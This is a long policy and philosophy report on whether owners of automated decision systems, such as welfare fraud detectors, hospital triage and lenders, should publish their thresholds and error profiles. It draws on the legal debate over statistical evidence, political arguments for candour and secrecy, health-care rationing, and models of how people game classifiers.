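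Thomson also argued that a higher probability does not supply what is missing. Someone who holds five of the 100 tickets in a lottery is 95% likely to lose. A friend who knows only the odds doesn't know that he will lose, and would do wrong to claim to know it and tell him to throw the tickets away. Selling more tickets would raise the probability that he loses, but it would not change this. Thomson compares a verdict to giving someone your word, which requires something like a guarantee that what you say is true. The more harm a mistake would do compared with saying nothing, the surer the speaker must be of having that guarantee. The relative harm of the two errors therefore matters on her account too, but odds do not become a guarantee just because a mistake would do relatively little harm.

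Enoch and colleagues focus on whether a court's belief is sensitive, meaning that the court would probably not have held it had it been false. If the bus had belonged to another company, the eyewitness would probably have said so, and the court would not have blamed Blue Bus. But a court that relied on market share would have blamed Blue Bus anyway, because the company would still have run 70% of the buses. Roush (2020) argues in *Knowledge, Evidence, and Naked Statistics* that probability theory can describe this weakness by comparing how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false. The witness's report is more likely if the bus belonged to Blue Bus, while the market share is the same either way.

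One of Wells's other versions is hard to reconcile with either account, if the accounts are meant to explain how people react. An investigator compared the tyre tracks at the scene with ten buses from each company, and the tracks matched eight of the blue buses and two of the grey ones. The bus that killed the dog made those tracks, so they are causally connected to the accident. The evidence is also sensitive, since eight of the ten grey buses would have left tracks that didn't match. Yet mock jurors were still much less willing to find the blue company liable than when they read about the attendant's log.

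The philosopher Martin Smith's account fits this result better. He argues that evidence supports a conclusion in the right way, which he calls normic support, only if we would need an explanation should the conclusion turn out false. If an eyewitness is wrong, there must be an explanation, such as bad light or a lie, but if a grey bus left the tyre tracks, nothing needs explaining, because two grey buses have those tyres. Sarah Moss argues instead that legal proof requires knowledge, which jurors lack if they can't rule out that the defendant is an exception.

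Enoch and colleagues doubt that courts should care about knowledge for its own sake. They ask readers to choose between two criminal justice systems for their children. One convicts only when its courts know that the accused is guilty. The other's courts have less respectable grounds for belief but convict fewer innocent people. Choosing the first, they write, would be "an objectionable kind of epistemological fetishism". This is a strong objection to discarding good evidence, and it applies equally when a hospital or welfare office replaces an accurate score with a less accurate official because the official seems to judge people as individuals.

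Others reject the distinction altogether. Krauss argues in *Statistical Evidence* (2022) that statistical evidence should be enough on its own, even for a criminal conviction. Sceptics of the distinction can point out that eyewitness testimony is also statistical, because a court relies on a witness on the grounds that most identifications like hers are correct. Ross more moderately rejects blanket criticism of bare statistics but holds that criminal proof needs a particularly exacting interpretation. Shaviro would let purely statistical verdicts stand, but Callen argues in *Adjudication and the Appearance of Statistical Evidence* that Shaviro makes flawed assumptions about the nature of proof. The sceptics are right that testimony is fallible and that its reliability is a frequency. But a practical argument for the distinction holds even if both kinds of evidence are equally accurate.

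### The incentive to obey the law

Enoch and colleagues base this argument on Chris Sanchirico's work on evidence about a defendant's character. People have more reason to obey the law if obeying it makes them less likely to pay a penalty. Suppose gatecrashers face a $100 penalty, and a camera identifies 70% of them but also wrongly identifies 10% of the people who paid. The expected penalty is then $70 for gatecrashers and $10 for people who paid, so a $10 ticket is worth buying. If the court instead penalised everyone because most spectators were gatecrashers, buying a ticket would not reduce anyone's penalty.

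The incentive to obey the law is the penalty multiplied by the difference between an offender's and an innocent person's chances of receiving it. If the welfare office penalised every claimant it flagged, setting A would penalise 80% of fraudsters and 10% of honest claimants, a difference of 70 percentage points. Setting B would penalise 50% and 2%, a difference of 48 points. Setting A would appear to deter fraud more strongly, although it would penalise five times as many honest people. An outsider could make this comparison from a published error profile but not from a threshold.

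But the calculation can be badly wrong if a claimant's score does not depend on what he does. Suppose 1,350 of the office's 10,000 claims come from one district, and 400 of those are fraudulent. The other 8,650 claims include the remaining 100 frauds. If the office flagged everyone in that district, it would catch 400 frauds and flag 950 honest claimants, the same error profile as setting A. Yet cheating would not change anyone's chance of being flagged, because the flag would depend only on the district. An error profile compares different people, whereas the incentive depends on what would happen to the same person if he behaved differently. To judge the incentive, an auditor also needs to know which facts about a claimant affect his score.

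This argument applies best to systems that penalise people for something they chose to do. Hospitals do not rank patients to deter illness, and Enoch and colleagues cite Amit Pundik's observation that people willingly rely on statistics for a medical diagnosis.

### Scores as evidence about a person

In 2023 Schmidt, Sesing-Wagenpfeil and Köhl applied the debate to software in the courts. They raise problems for predictions that rest on bare statistical evidence, such as those from COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. If a defendant with a high score does not reoffend, that needs no explanation, because some people with high scores never do. The defendant also cannot lower his current score by resolving to stay out of trouble. But they also discuss *People v. Chubbs*, a case that involved DNA software, and argue that such software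 can sometimes provide individualised evidence on Smith's account, even when police found the suspect by searching a database.

A fraud detector can combine both kinds of evidence. If an honest claimant scores high because an employer's records show undeclared wages, the score needs an explanation, such as a clerical error or a confusion of names, whereas a high score based on the claimant's district does not. Publishing a 17% threshold does not remove this difference, and neither does raising the threshold to 99%, for the reason Thomson gave about lotteries. Publishing the threshold may only make clear to claimants that the office is treating them as members of a group.

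Publishing the error profile could also give claimants whose payments were stopped a legal argument. *The Incompatibility of Due Process and Naked Statistical Evidence* proposes that a court should not use a statistic against any member of a group if it applies equally to all of them and they cannot all be liable. If an office stopped all 1,350 payments in the district and published that 950 of the claims were honest, it would have proved that the claims cannot all be fraudulent. The proposal was written for trials, and the case for it weakens as the probability of guilt rises, but it would be strongest at 30%.

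Disclosure does more to address the problem Kaye identified. He suspected that the rodeo's figures overstated the case against each spectator because they left out what further inquiry would have revealed. If an office audits its flags and publishes the results, others can check whether its scores overstate the case in the same way. Kaye also suggested that courts might discount bare statistics to make plaintiffs look for better evidence. An office can do something similar by announcing that a high score may start an investigation but may never, by itself, stop a payment. Claimants could hold the office to that rule without knowing the threshold.

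## Political arguments for candour and for silence

Tribe was less troubled by numbers in general rules than by numbers in verdicts, and an agency that automates its decisions adopts a general rule. Whether officials should publish such a rule depends partly on how people who disagree can govern together. Lawyers, political theorists and doctors were debating that question long before machine learning.

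### What officials have to tell the engineers

Coyle and Weller (2020), in *"Explaining" machine learning reveals policy challenges*, observe that machine learning requires officials to make their objectives explicit, which may expose tradeoffs that had been implicit and obscured. The public may then have to debate how much weight each aim deserves. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021), in *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers*, describe how this happens when an engineer trains a model, which requires past cases with known outcomes and an exact statement of how bad each wrong prediction is. A caseworker can decide claims for a whole career without writing such a statement.

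Once an error tradeoff is stated explicitly, other people can debate, audit and change it, which they can hardly do with a rule that exists only in an official's habits. Ludwig and Mullainathan report that the most lenient fifth of New York City judges released defendants before trial at a rate nearly 25 percentage points higher than the least lenient fifth did. In Louisiana, judges gave sentences about 6% longer after the state university's football team suffered an upset loss, a pattern no judge would have described to an auditor. Ludwig and Mullainathan conclude that the faults of well-regulated algorithms are easier to diagnose and fix than those of human psychology.

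They also think that current rules give the people who build and buy these systems weak incentives to make good choices, which is why the condition about regulation matters. An objective that an engineer has typed into a training program is explicit only to those who can read the program. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, warns that officials may leave the objective to technologists, who have no authority to choose it for a public body and may pick whatever is technically convenient. He writes that the move to algorithms in organ transplantation put utilitarian aims, such as saving the most lives, ahead of other values without much public awareness or debate. Automation gives officials a definite objective they could publish, but those who benefit from leaving it unstated have little reason to disclose it.

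### Agreement without a shared aim

Coyle also set out the case against candour, in *The tensions between explainable AI and good public policy* (Brookings, 2020). Many policies have no stated aim because they are compromises between people who wanted different things. Suppose a government offers emergency loans to businesses during a pandemic. Ministers may disagree about whether the money should go to the firms with the most employees or to those most likely to repay, and still agree on the criteria for a loan. If they automate the decision, they have to specify whether the aim is to save jobs, maximise repayments or do some of both. People who disagree about whether punishment is for retribution or rehabilitation can likewise agree on sentencing guidelines, but they might not if they had to name one objective.

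The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1995) calls such bargains "incompletely theorized agreements" in a paper of that title. He describes how people settle legal disputes by agreeing on the result and a narrow explanation for it, without trying to agree on deeper principles. When they disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more particular. He regards this as an important source of social stability and a way for people with different beliefs to show each other respect.

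Narayanan draws on a related argument by the political scientist Charles Lindblom. In 1959, Lindblom wrote that administrators cannot rank their values in the abstract, because the ranking depends on what each choice would sacrifice. He knew of no precise way to describe how he weighed speed against accuracy in government decisions except to say which policies he would choose.

These are good arguments against making officials agree on a philosophy before they act, but officials can agree on a threshold without sharing a philosophy. Suppose three members of the welfare office's board support setting A, the lower of its two thresholds. One wants to recover money, another wants to deter fraud, and the third thinks a flag is harmless because it only leads to a phone call. They can still publish the setting, along with the 150 extra frauds it catches and the 760 extra honest claimants it flags.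 Lindblom also thought officials discover what they value by comparing options and their consequences, as the board would do with its two settings. The board would find it much harder to announce a cost ratio first and derive the setting from it.

Publishing the setting would still be less comfortable than saying nothing, because critics could accuse the board of treating five honest people as worth one fraudster. Coyle accepts that more openness about objectives might eventually be healthy for democracies, but she doubts it would resolve political conflicts where people already distrust the police or the welfare system. She thinks governments should make those institutions trustworthy before automating them.

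Coyle's main example supports candour more than silence. When the pandemic stopped British school exams in 2020, the government used an algorithm to adjust the grades teachers had predicted. It relied heavily on each school's past results, so it marked down the best pupils at schools that usually did badly. It left out small classes, which spared many affluent private schools. After a few days of protest, the government went back to the teachers' grades. Coyle writes that officials had not publicly stated their aim of preventing grade inflation, and that statisticians might otherwise have warned them of the consequences. The aim still conflicted with fairness to individual pupils, but the public argument about it came only after the pupils had received their grades.

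The tradeoff that people fear to discuss is sometimes milder than they expect. Coyle worries that a bail algorithm could shrink the jail population but detain a higher proportion of people from minority groups. But Narayanan cites a simulation by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues in which an algorithm cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime, or crime by up to 24.7% with no change in jailing, while reducing racial disparities. A court would still have to make a value judgement about where to set its threshold between those two results.

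### Tragic choices

Guido Calabresi and Philip Bobbitt made a deeper argument for silence in their book *Tragic Choices* (1978). The book is about goods too scarce for everyone who needs them, and most of its examples come from medical technology, as Kirkus Reviews noted. A society that openly decides who will go without a life-saving treatment contradicts its own claim that life is beyond price. Calabresi and Bobbitt argued that societies therefore tend to hide such choices, for instance by leaving them to markets or to juries that give no reasons. Hiding the choices lets people keep professing that life is beyond price, and professing it may lead them to treat one another better. Tribe similarly feared that openly accepting wrongful convictions would make people callous.

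Futility Closet's *The Evil Deity* (2010) reproduces a puzzle that Calabresi used to put to his students. A deity offers society any gift it likes, except one that saves lives. In return, he will pick a thousand young people at random each year to die horribly. Almost all the students refuse. Calabresi then asks how the gift differs from the car, which was killing about 55,000 people a year. The students already live with a far worse trade than the one they refuse, but nobody ever proposed it to them.

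The puzzle can equally be used to argue for counting the deaths. People who treat road deaths as nobody's decision are less likely to ask whether safer roads would be worth the money. In an interview with Barsotti (2014), in *A Scholar on the Bench*, Calabresi, by then a judge, criticised judges who call a statute vague so that they can interpret it as they wish. He called this a "subterfuge" and said, "As a scholar, I am always candid." He was talking about statutes, not kidneys, but his remark makes it hard to treat him as recommending that officials mislead the public.

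Concealment also works only until people discover it. Nobody chose the number of road deaths, and a jury can honestly say that it looked only at the case before it. But a hospital chooses the cut-off it sets for intensive care, and a lawsuit or a leak may reveal the record of that choice. The public would then learn that the hospital had set a limit and hidden it.

### Separate rules for officials and the public

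*Decision Rules and Conduct Rules* (Dan-Cohen, 1984) gives a reason for silence. It distinguishes rules that tell the public how to behave from rules that tell officials how to decide. Dan-Cohen, a legal theorist, imagines the two groups in separate soundproof rooms, each hearing only its own rules, and calls this "acoustic separation". His reasoning applies to duress, the defence that someone committed a crime under a threat. Lawmakers want people to resist threats, so they would not tell the public about the defence. They also think it unfair to punish someone for giving in to pressure that the judge might not have withstood, so they would tell judges to apply it. If the public never heard the judges' rule, the law could show compassion without weakening deterrence.

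Real legal systems achieve some of this separation because few people read the law. Legal Theory Lexicon (2003) describes how judges might declare, in terms everyone understands, that ignorance of the law is no excuse, while using a technical doctrine about mental states to excuse some ignorant defendants. A welfare office does something similar if it tells claimants to report every change in their income but investigates only when fraud is at least 17% likely, a threshold that would weaken the reporting rule if it were published.

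Dan-Cohen said that he was describing this practice, not endorsing it. He concluded that it is compatible with the rule of law but raises moral dilemmas that the law cannot escape. He also observed that when officials are secretly more lenient than the public rule, nobody is likely to complain of having expected a punishment and not received it. This limits the argument's scope, because a fraud threshold also decides how many honest people the office will flag, and those people do have a complaint. An argument for hidden leniency gives the office no reason to hide the threshold from them. In a hospital, a hidden tolerance for false negatives is not leniency, because it harms the patients whom the system wrongly passes over.

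The welfare office could try to publish only the errors that harm honest claimants. Under setting A, it could announce that 950 of its 1,350 flags were wrong. Nobody could tell from this alone how many frauds it had missed. But if it added that it had flagged 10% of honest claimants, a reader who knew there were 10,000 claims could work out that 9,500 were honest and 500 fraudulent, so it had missed 100 frauds. Dan-Cohen noted in a footnote that people might guess officials' rules from the pattern of their decisions. This is easier when software applies the same threshold to every case.

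### The dispute over rationing in health care

Health services offer the closest precedent, because they have had to choose whether to state how they ration care. Under explicit rationing, managers and doctors follow formal policies or guidelines, as *A Theoretical Framework of Implicit Care Rationing in Australian Long‐Term Aged Care* (2026) explains. Implicit rationing leaves the choice to professional judgement, often at the bedside. *Hidden bedside rationing in the Netherlands* (2021) cites a definition of bedside rationing as a doctor withholding a beneficial service because of what it would cost someone other than the patient.

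The sociologist David Mechanic defended implicit rationing in 1995. He expected explicit rules to concentrate conflict, make people more aware of what they were being denied, and prove politically unstable. He also thought that doctors working within a fixed budget could respond to differences between patients that no rule would capture. From 1997, the philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin addressed the same problem with a procedure they called accountability for reasonableness. Because they accepted that people would keep disagreeing about the principles of rationing, they asked decision-makers to publish their reasons, to rely only on reasons that fair-minded people would consider relevant, and to let patients appeal and have the policy revised. The procedure also required someone to enforce these conditions, but it did not require a formula.

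Later evidence gives each side some support. In *Medical rationing choices of laypeople and clinicians are often illogical and inconsistent*, Heydari, Meyer and Chabris (2025) asked 2,007 laypeople and 1,256 clinicians to make hypothetical rationing decisions during the first year of the Covid-19 pandemic. The choice between two patients could change when the researchers added a third who logically should not have received the treatment. Participants also made choices that contradicted general policies they endorsed. Some of what Mechanic valued as sensitivity to the individual case may therefore be inconsistency, although hypothetical cases leave out much of what a doctor learns from meeting a patient.

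Mechanic's argument looks stronger on trust. *Rationing cancer treatment* (2018) is an interview study in Norway, where patients have a legal right to care based on explicit criteria. All the participants supported such criteria in principle, but they distrusted the central process that applied them and worried about the patient in front of them.

Mechanic's argument is much weaker as a defence of unpublished thresholds. He wanted professionals to have discretion because they know their patients. A secret threshold is the same for every patient, so a hospital that uses one gives up the flexibility of implicit rationing without gaining the openness of explicit rationing. His argument fits only if a doctor reviews each score and often departs from it.

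Lindberg, Broström and Johansson (2023), in *An Egalitarian Perspective on Information Sharing*, extend the case for openness from policies to individual patients. In one of their examples, Bill needs dialysis and fears that he cannot manage it at home. His doctor persuades him by saying that home treatment is gentler and will preserve his remaining kidney function. This is true, but the main reason for recommending home treatment is that the hospital's dialysis unit has too little room. In another example, Amy goes to the emergency room with chest pain, and a doctor sends her home. She is likely to conclude that there was no medical reason to stay, although the hospital would have kept her overnight if more beds had been available.

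Lindberg and colleagues consider such omissions dishonest because they leave patients with false beliefs about their own health. They would reverse the usual burden of proof, so that doctors need a reason to withhold how priorities affected a patient's care. They accept that a shortage of time, too much information or the risk of serious distress can be good reasons, and that doctors need not explain the national health budget. They reply to the objection that candour would damage trust by calling it speculative and arguing that trust would be undeserved if it depended on concealment. The second reply is right about what patients are owed, but patients who stop trusting a hospital may still stay away when they need care.

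Amy also needs fairly little information. If the hospital had sent her home because of a low triage score, she would need to know that it had set the cut-off by the number of free beds, and that a low score did not mean she was well. She would learn little from the cut-off itself.

### Reasons and a ranking without a single number

An owner can take a middle course between full disclosure and silence by publishing its reasons and saying which error it considers worse, without committing to a single cost ratio. *Toward a Hybrid Theory of How to Allocate Health-related Resources* (2023) provides a philosophical argument for this middle course. Several values bear on who should receive scarce care, including improving health as much as possible and giving priority to need, and together they do not always determine one best allocation. An owner who announced a ratio of 4.7 to one would claim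 more precision than its reasons could support.

Ranking the two errors, even without giving an exact ratio, limits which settings an office can use. If the welfare office says that a wrongful flag is worse than a missed fraud, it cannot use setting A, where each extra fraud caught brings five more wrongful flags. Setting B catches 250 frauds and produces 190 wrongful flags, so the office can defend it only if a wrongful flag is at most about 1.3 times as bad as a missed fraud. Above that ratio, flagging nobody would be better. With calibrated scores, the ranking requires a threshold above 50%. If the office added that a wrongful flag is less than ten times as bad, the threshold would have to lie between 50% and 91%. An auditor who knew the exact threshold could confirm that it was consistent with the office's statements without revealing it to the public.

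Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, recommends public reasons of a similar kind. He argues that a system can work well and still not be perceived as legitimate. He suggests that owners who cannot explain each decision publish stable principles on what the system is meant to do and what it will not do. People facing serious consequences would also get a short letter of reasons in plain language and a reliable way to have the decision reconsidered. Abiri draws on research suggesting that people accept even unfavourable decisions more readily when authorities explain them, a claim that experimenters have tested directly.

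Narayanan would not treat error rates as enough to judge a system, even if its owner published all of them. He discusses ProPublica's 2016 investigation, which reported that the COMPAS reoffending score had nearly twice as high a false positive rate for black defendants as for white ones. Even if the rates had been equal, people could still have asked whether a state may jail someone for a crime it only predicts. He also describes companies that advertise that their hiring software has passed bias audits but, as far as he knows, have never let independent auditors check whether it predicts job performance. Companies could use published error rates as advertising in the same way.

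Narayanan notes that Dutch officials used an automated system to accuse people of welfare fraud without giving them an opportunity to appeal, and the scandal brought down the government in 2021. Publishing a cost ratio would not have let those people appeal. Narayanan still wants the public to be able to understand the goals of such systems. Like Lindblom, he doubts that people can settle those goals in advance, so he wants the public to deliberate while engineers build and test the model, when people can see the effects of each choice.

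Good reasons and a fair appeal also don't settle who should make the choice. Abiri considers Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's moderation decisions and publishes its reasoning. He thinks such procedures can make moderation less arbitrary but cannot justify giving a company so much power over public speech. He therefore wants public law to bind platforms' rules and give the people affected a way to challenge and shape them.

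## Gaming, trade secrets and the duty to disclose

Organisations that keep their thresholds secret usually say that people who know the rule will game it, and suppliers often add that the rule is a trade secret. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, give the example of New York City school officials, who offer both reasons for not telling parents how the admissions lottery combines priority rules with random numbers. Parents who understood the lottery might list different schools, but they could not change their child's number. Whether disclosure helps people cheat depends on what the owner discloses and what people can do with it.

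### What a published threshold gives away

Suppose the welfare office announces that it checks every claim with expenses above 30% of income. A self-employed claimant who earned $20,000 and planned to invent $9,000 of expenses now knows to stop at $6,000, and he can do so because he controls the figure he reports. He would steal less than he had planned, but before long many false claims would sit just under 30%, and the office would spend much of its time checking honest people with high costs.

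Now suppose the office announces that it investigates claims with a fraud score of 17% or more, and that it catches 80% of frauds and flags 10% of honest claimants. The same man learns that the office will probably catch him, but not what to write on the form to avoid it, because he doesn't know how the office calculates the score. The error rates could still affect whether he cheats. If the office used setting B, he would learn that half of all frauds get through, and he might decide to take the risk. Publication would then weaken deterrence.

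A published cut-off is much more useful to people who can see their own scores. If claimants could submit drafts and see how each one scored, a fraudster could keep adjusting his claim until it scored 16%. He could do nearly the same without a published cut-off if the office immediately told him whether it had flagged each draft. People who can't see their scores have less use for a cut-off. Apple, for example, published the match threshold for its planned scanner for child abuse images, but users would not have seen how many matches they had.

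Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, argued that people can game algorithms only in a narrow range of situations, even after substantial disclosure. Their 2026 article lists four conditions for gaming. The facts that the system uses must be a loose enough proxy for what the decider wants to know. People must be able to change those facts, and the change must be worthwhile for them. The change must also not make them more deserving of the decision they want. The 30% rule meets all four conditions. People can't game a rule based on age because they can't change their age, and a job applicant who takes a course to satisfy an employer's software may become a better candidate, which would not be gaming. Claimants can't learn from an error profile which facts to change.

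Cofone and Strandburg also argue that accurate criteria are usually hard to game. A charity that wants committed staff could look for applicants who have volunteered ten hours a week for five years, and few uncommitted people would do that to get a job. Many would volunteer for ten hours in total if that were enough, but such a short stint was never good evidence of commitment. They allow for exceptions, such as a gang's secret meeting place, which is an accurate sign of membership until the gang learns that the police know about it and moves. Fraud detection probably has many such exceptions. Several false claims may share a bank account, but only until the fraudsters find out that the office looks for shared accounts. The office has a good reason to keep such details secret, but that reason does not apply to its error rates.

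### When secrecy makes decisions worse

Computer scientists study gaming through models of strategic classification, a game between a decider and the people it decides about. The decider first chooses a rule. People then change their features, meaning the recorded facts about them, if a better decision is worth more to them than the money or effort the change takes.

Suppose a lender wants to approve applicants with a true score of 60 or more. A loan is valuable enough that applicants will raise their scores by up to 10 points to get one, perhaps by opening credit cards they don't need. If the lender publishes a pass mark of 60, everyone who starts at 50 or above will get a loan. A lender that foresees this will publish 70 instead. Applicants between 60 and 70 will raise their scores to 70, nobody below 60 will reach it, and the lender will approve exactly the people it wanted. But some deserving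 applicants will have had to inflate their scores to get a loan. Researchers call this the social burden.

Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, asked what happens if the lender raises its pass mark in this way but keeps it secret, so that applicants have to infer it from decisions about other people. Suppose they all guess 69. Those who start between 60 and 69 raise their scores to 69, and those between 69 and 70 do nothing because they believe they have already passed. The lender refuses both groups, so every deserving applicant in the range misses out on a loan because of a one-point error. If they all guess 75 instead, those below 65 give up because they think the mark is out of reach, while those above 65 aim for 75 and pass.

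Ghalme and colleagues define the price of opacity as the error rate when the rule is secret minus the error rate when it is public. They prove that secrecy raises the error rate if it changes the decision for a share of people more than twice as large as the published rule's error rate. Secrecy can correct only mistakes the published rule makes, so every other decision it changes is a new mistake. If the published rule is wrong about 3% of people and secrecy changes the decision for 10%, secrecy corrects at most 3% and creates new mistakes for at least 7%, so the error rate rises by at least four percentage points.

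They also used 20,222 loan applications to Prosper, a peer-to-peer lending platform, to simulate how applicants would respond to public and secret rules. When applicants knew the rule, one designed to withstand gaming was about as accurate as an ordinary rule was when nobody changed their figures (84%). When each applicant had to learn the rule from a few decided cases, accuracy was about nine percentage points lower, and it was still about four points lower when they saw 4,096 cases. With few cases to learn from, the lender refused roughly half the deserving applicants it would have approved under a public rule. Secrecy was hardest on applicants with few connections to learn from. One simulated applicant would have received a loan by reporting her true figures, but the lender had refused nearly everyone she knew, so she changed her figures and was refused.

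The experiment is limited as evidence about lending because it treated the platform's own risk ratings, not actual repayment, as the correct answers. The theory also depends on a lender raising its bar to allow for gaming, and on deserving applicants then failing to clear the bar because it is secret. A lender that could predict applicants' guesses could set its bar accordingly, and Ghalme and colleagues found cases in which secrecy reduced errors. The welfare office would be in a similar position to the lender in the theory if it expected fraudsters to understate their expenses and secretly lowered its limit from 30% to 24%. It would then check honest claimants with expenses of 27%, whom it never meant to check. The theory's result would not apply if the office kept the limit at 30% and claimants had no idea that expenses mattered.

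People who can't see the current rule may also guess it from old ones. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, consider university applicants who prepare for last year's cut-offs, or for an average of past years'. They prove that hiding the current rule can multiply the number of mistakes in the worst case. Depending on the setting, the multiplier is either the number of different starting records that people can make look alike or a factor that grows with how long people remember old rules. If each year's rule counts for 90% as much as the next year's, this factor is ten. The proof assumes that some fixed rule would classify everyone correctly if people knew it and responded to it, and a worst-case bound doesn't show how many extra mistakes a typical university would make.

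### Publishing a rule to change behaviour

In these lending models, people change only how they appear to the lender. *Algorithmic Transparency With Strategic Users* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) adds a feature that makes people better at the job. A firm wants to hire talented applicants but can't observe talent. It can observe a qualification that raises a worker's output and a trait, such as wearing glasses, that happens to be more common among talented people. Applicants know that the qualification matters, but they learn about the trait only if the firm publishes its rule. All of them then acquire the trait at almost no cost, and it no longer helps the firm identify talent.

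The firm may still gain from publishing, even though this looks like the perfect case for secrecy. Suppose there are 100 applicants, half of them talented, and the wage is $100. Talented workers produce $150 each and the others produce nothing, while the qualification adds $50 to anyone's output. Of the 50 talented applicants, 40 have the trait, as do 10 of the other 50.

| Rule | Who gets the qualification | Whom the firm hires | Profit |
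|---|---|---|---|
| Secret | Nobody | The 50 with the trait | $1,000 |
| Published | Only the talented | The 50 talented | $5,000 |
| Published | Everyone | All 100 | $2,500 |
| Published | Nobody | Nobody | $0 |

Suppose the qualification costs talented applicants $60 and the others $120. Under the secret rule, talented applicants have an 80% chance of a job without the qualification, so they have little reason to pay for it. Once the firm publishes the rule and everyone has the trait, talented applicants need the qualification to stand out. The others won't pay $120 for a job worth $100, so the firm can now identify talent perfectly. If the qualification cost the others only $90, everyone would get it. The firm could no longer tell the two groups apart, but it would still earn more than before if the qualification added more than $35 to each worker's output.

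Publication can't help the firm unless it changes who gets the qualification. If only talented applicants would get it under either policy, the firm makes $5,000 both ways. If everyone would get it under either policy, the firm makes $3,500 by keeping the trait secret and $2,500 by revealing it. Wang and colleagues found that the firm and the applicants usually prefer opposite policies. In the $60 and $120 case, publication helps the firm but lowers a talented applicant's expected gain from $80 to $40 and every other applicant's from $20 to nothing.

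The result therefore depends on people having some way to become more deserving, and on this being easier for the people the decision-maker wants to select. Employers, lenders and universities can often meet these conditions. Fraud detection fits them poorly, because a fraudster who learns to keep tidier records is still committing fraud. Triage does too, because a patient who learns the criteria can claim to be more urgently ill but usually can't become so.

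### Disclosing part of a rule

Owners can also disclose part of a rule. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) considers people who share the same beliefs about which rules the owner might be using. It shows that releasing some true information can improve accuracy if the information is enough for qualified people to pass but not for unqualified people.

Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026), in *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, drop the assumption of shared beliefs. In their model, the decider publishes a range of possible rules that includes the real one, and a regulator limits how wide the range may be. For example, a firm might say its interview will test either problem-solving or knowledge of algorithms. Applicants who are good at both can be confident, while the rest would have to prepare for both. Hikri and Rosenfeld assume that people are cautious and change their features only if the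 change would satisfy every rule in the range. For a given rule, widening the range can only make it harder for deserving people to be sure of passing. But a decider allowed to be vaguer may choose a different rule, so the burden on deserving people need not rise overall. With the right amount of vagueness, decisions can even be more accurate than if nobody changed their features.

Their result on thresholds bears most directly on error tradeoffs. If people know how the score works and the owner hides only where the threshold falls within a published range, secrecy has a limited effect, because cautious people aim for the strictest threshold in the range. An owner who has disclosed how the score works therefore gains little by hiding the threshold. If the score is secret, publishing the threshold usually gives away little. Owners who want to prevent gaming should mostly protect the details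 of the score.

Such models can refute the claim that secrecy always makes decisions more accurate, and they show that its effect depends on facts such as what people can change and what they already know. They can't show how often real organisations meet these conditions, and the experiments on real data use simulated people. None of the models covers an owner who publishes only its error profile. They also measure success mainly by accuracy or profit, which leaves out the value of letting the public judge how an agency treats people.

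### Why owners' reasons for secrecy need checking

Cofone and Strandburg doubt that deciders can be trusted to weigh these costs and benefits fairly. They see a principal-agent problem, which arises when someone acts on another's behalf but has different interests and better information. In their account, the public is the principal, and government agencies are its agents because they exercise power the public delegated to them. Cofone and Strandburg extend this to private employers, landlords and lenders because anti-discrimination and consumer protection laws give them public duties. Readers who think a private lender owes the public nothing beyond obeying those laws could still accept the practical point that much of the harm from a lender's errors falls on other people, who can't see whether the lender could have avoided them.

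Deciders may neglect the public's interest when they design a system, by spending too little on accuracy or concentrating on the errors for which people will blame them. When a court releases a defendant who then reoffends, the mistake is far more visible than an unnecessary detention. Automation moves discretion over these choices to the people who design or buy the software. Deciders may then resist disclosure to avoid criticism of the system. They won't defend secrecy by admitting to a careless design, so they have reason to exaggerate the risk of gaming and the value of trade secrets.

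Trade secrecy benefits the public mainly by encouraging companies to invest in better products, since competitors can't immediately copy them. This justification doesn't apply to software an agency writes for itself. It is also weak for software an agency commissions, because the contract price already covers development. It is stronger when an agency buys a ready-made product. Even then, Cofone and Strandburg argue, the usual limits on trade secrecy work badly. Competitors can't buy and take apart a system that runs inside an agency on data nobody else has, as they could with a machine. Buyers also struggle to judge the quality of such systems, so protecting secrets may reward investment in the wrong things.

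The case for protecting an error profile as a trade secret is particularly weak. A supplier may lose customers if it discloses a high error rate, but competitors won't learn how to copy its product.

### Error profiles as warning signs

Cofone and Strandburg would require owners of important systems to routinely disclose the systems' error profiles and the distribution of decisions across groups. Regulators and courts would use this information to decide what else the owners have to reveal. People who want to sue over an automated decision often need some evidence of a fault before a court will order disclosure, and an error profile could provide it.

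Cofone and Strandburg use different error terms from this report. They call a decision positive if it benefits the person, so an honest claimant whose payments an office wrongly stops is a false negative in their article. In this report, that claimant is a fraud detector's false positive, and a fraudster who gets through is a false negative. The two usages agree for systems that award loans or jobs. Cofone and Strandburg depart from their own definition when they write that PredPol, a predictive policing program, produced more than 99% false positives, because a wrongful police flag would be a false negative under that definition. A disclosure law would have to define these terms, or agencies could publish figures that look comparable but aren't.

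They see little reason for suspicion if a system makes few errors of either kind for every group. If it makes many of both kinds, they want the owner to justify using it at all. They give little weight to fears of gaming such a system, because people who change its decision may well be correcting a mistake. The difficult cases are systems in between that make far more errors of one kind than the other, or treat groups differently. For these they propose a rebuttable presumption in favour of further disclosure, so the owner would have to reveal more unless it could justify the pattern.

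Some lopsided error patterns are easy to justify. Cofone and Strandburg consider it almost certainly worse to deny food stamps to a family that needs them than to give them to a family that doesn't, so they would prefer a system that makes the second mistake more often. Setting A would therefore need a strong defence if the welfare office stopped the payments of every claimant it flagged.

However, "lopsided" could refer to the number of errors or to their rates. Setting A produces 950 wrongful flags and 100 missed frauds, so by number it seems to err heavily against honest claimants. But it flags only 10% of honest claimants and misses 20% of frauds, so by rate it seems to err in their favour. Both descriptions are correct, and they differ because honest claims are much more common than fraudulent ones. Cofone and Strandburg write that random errors should produce a symmetric profile, but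 neither equal numbers nor equal rates is a neutral starting point.

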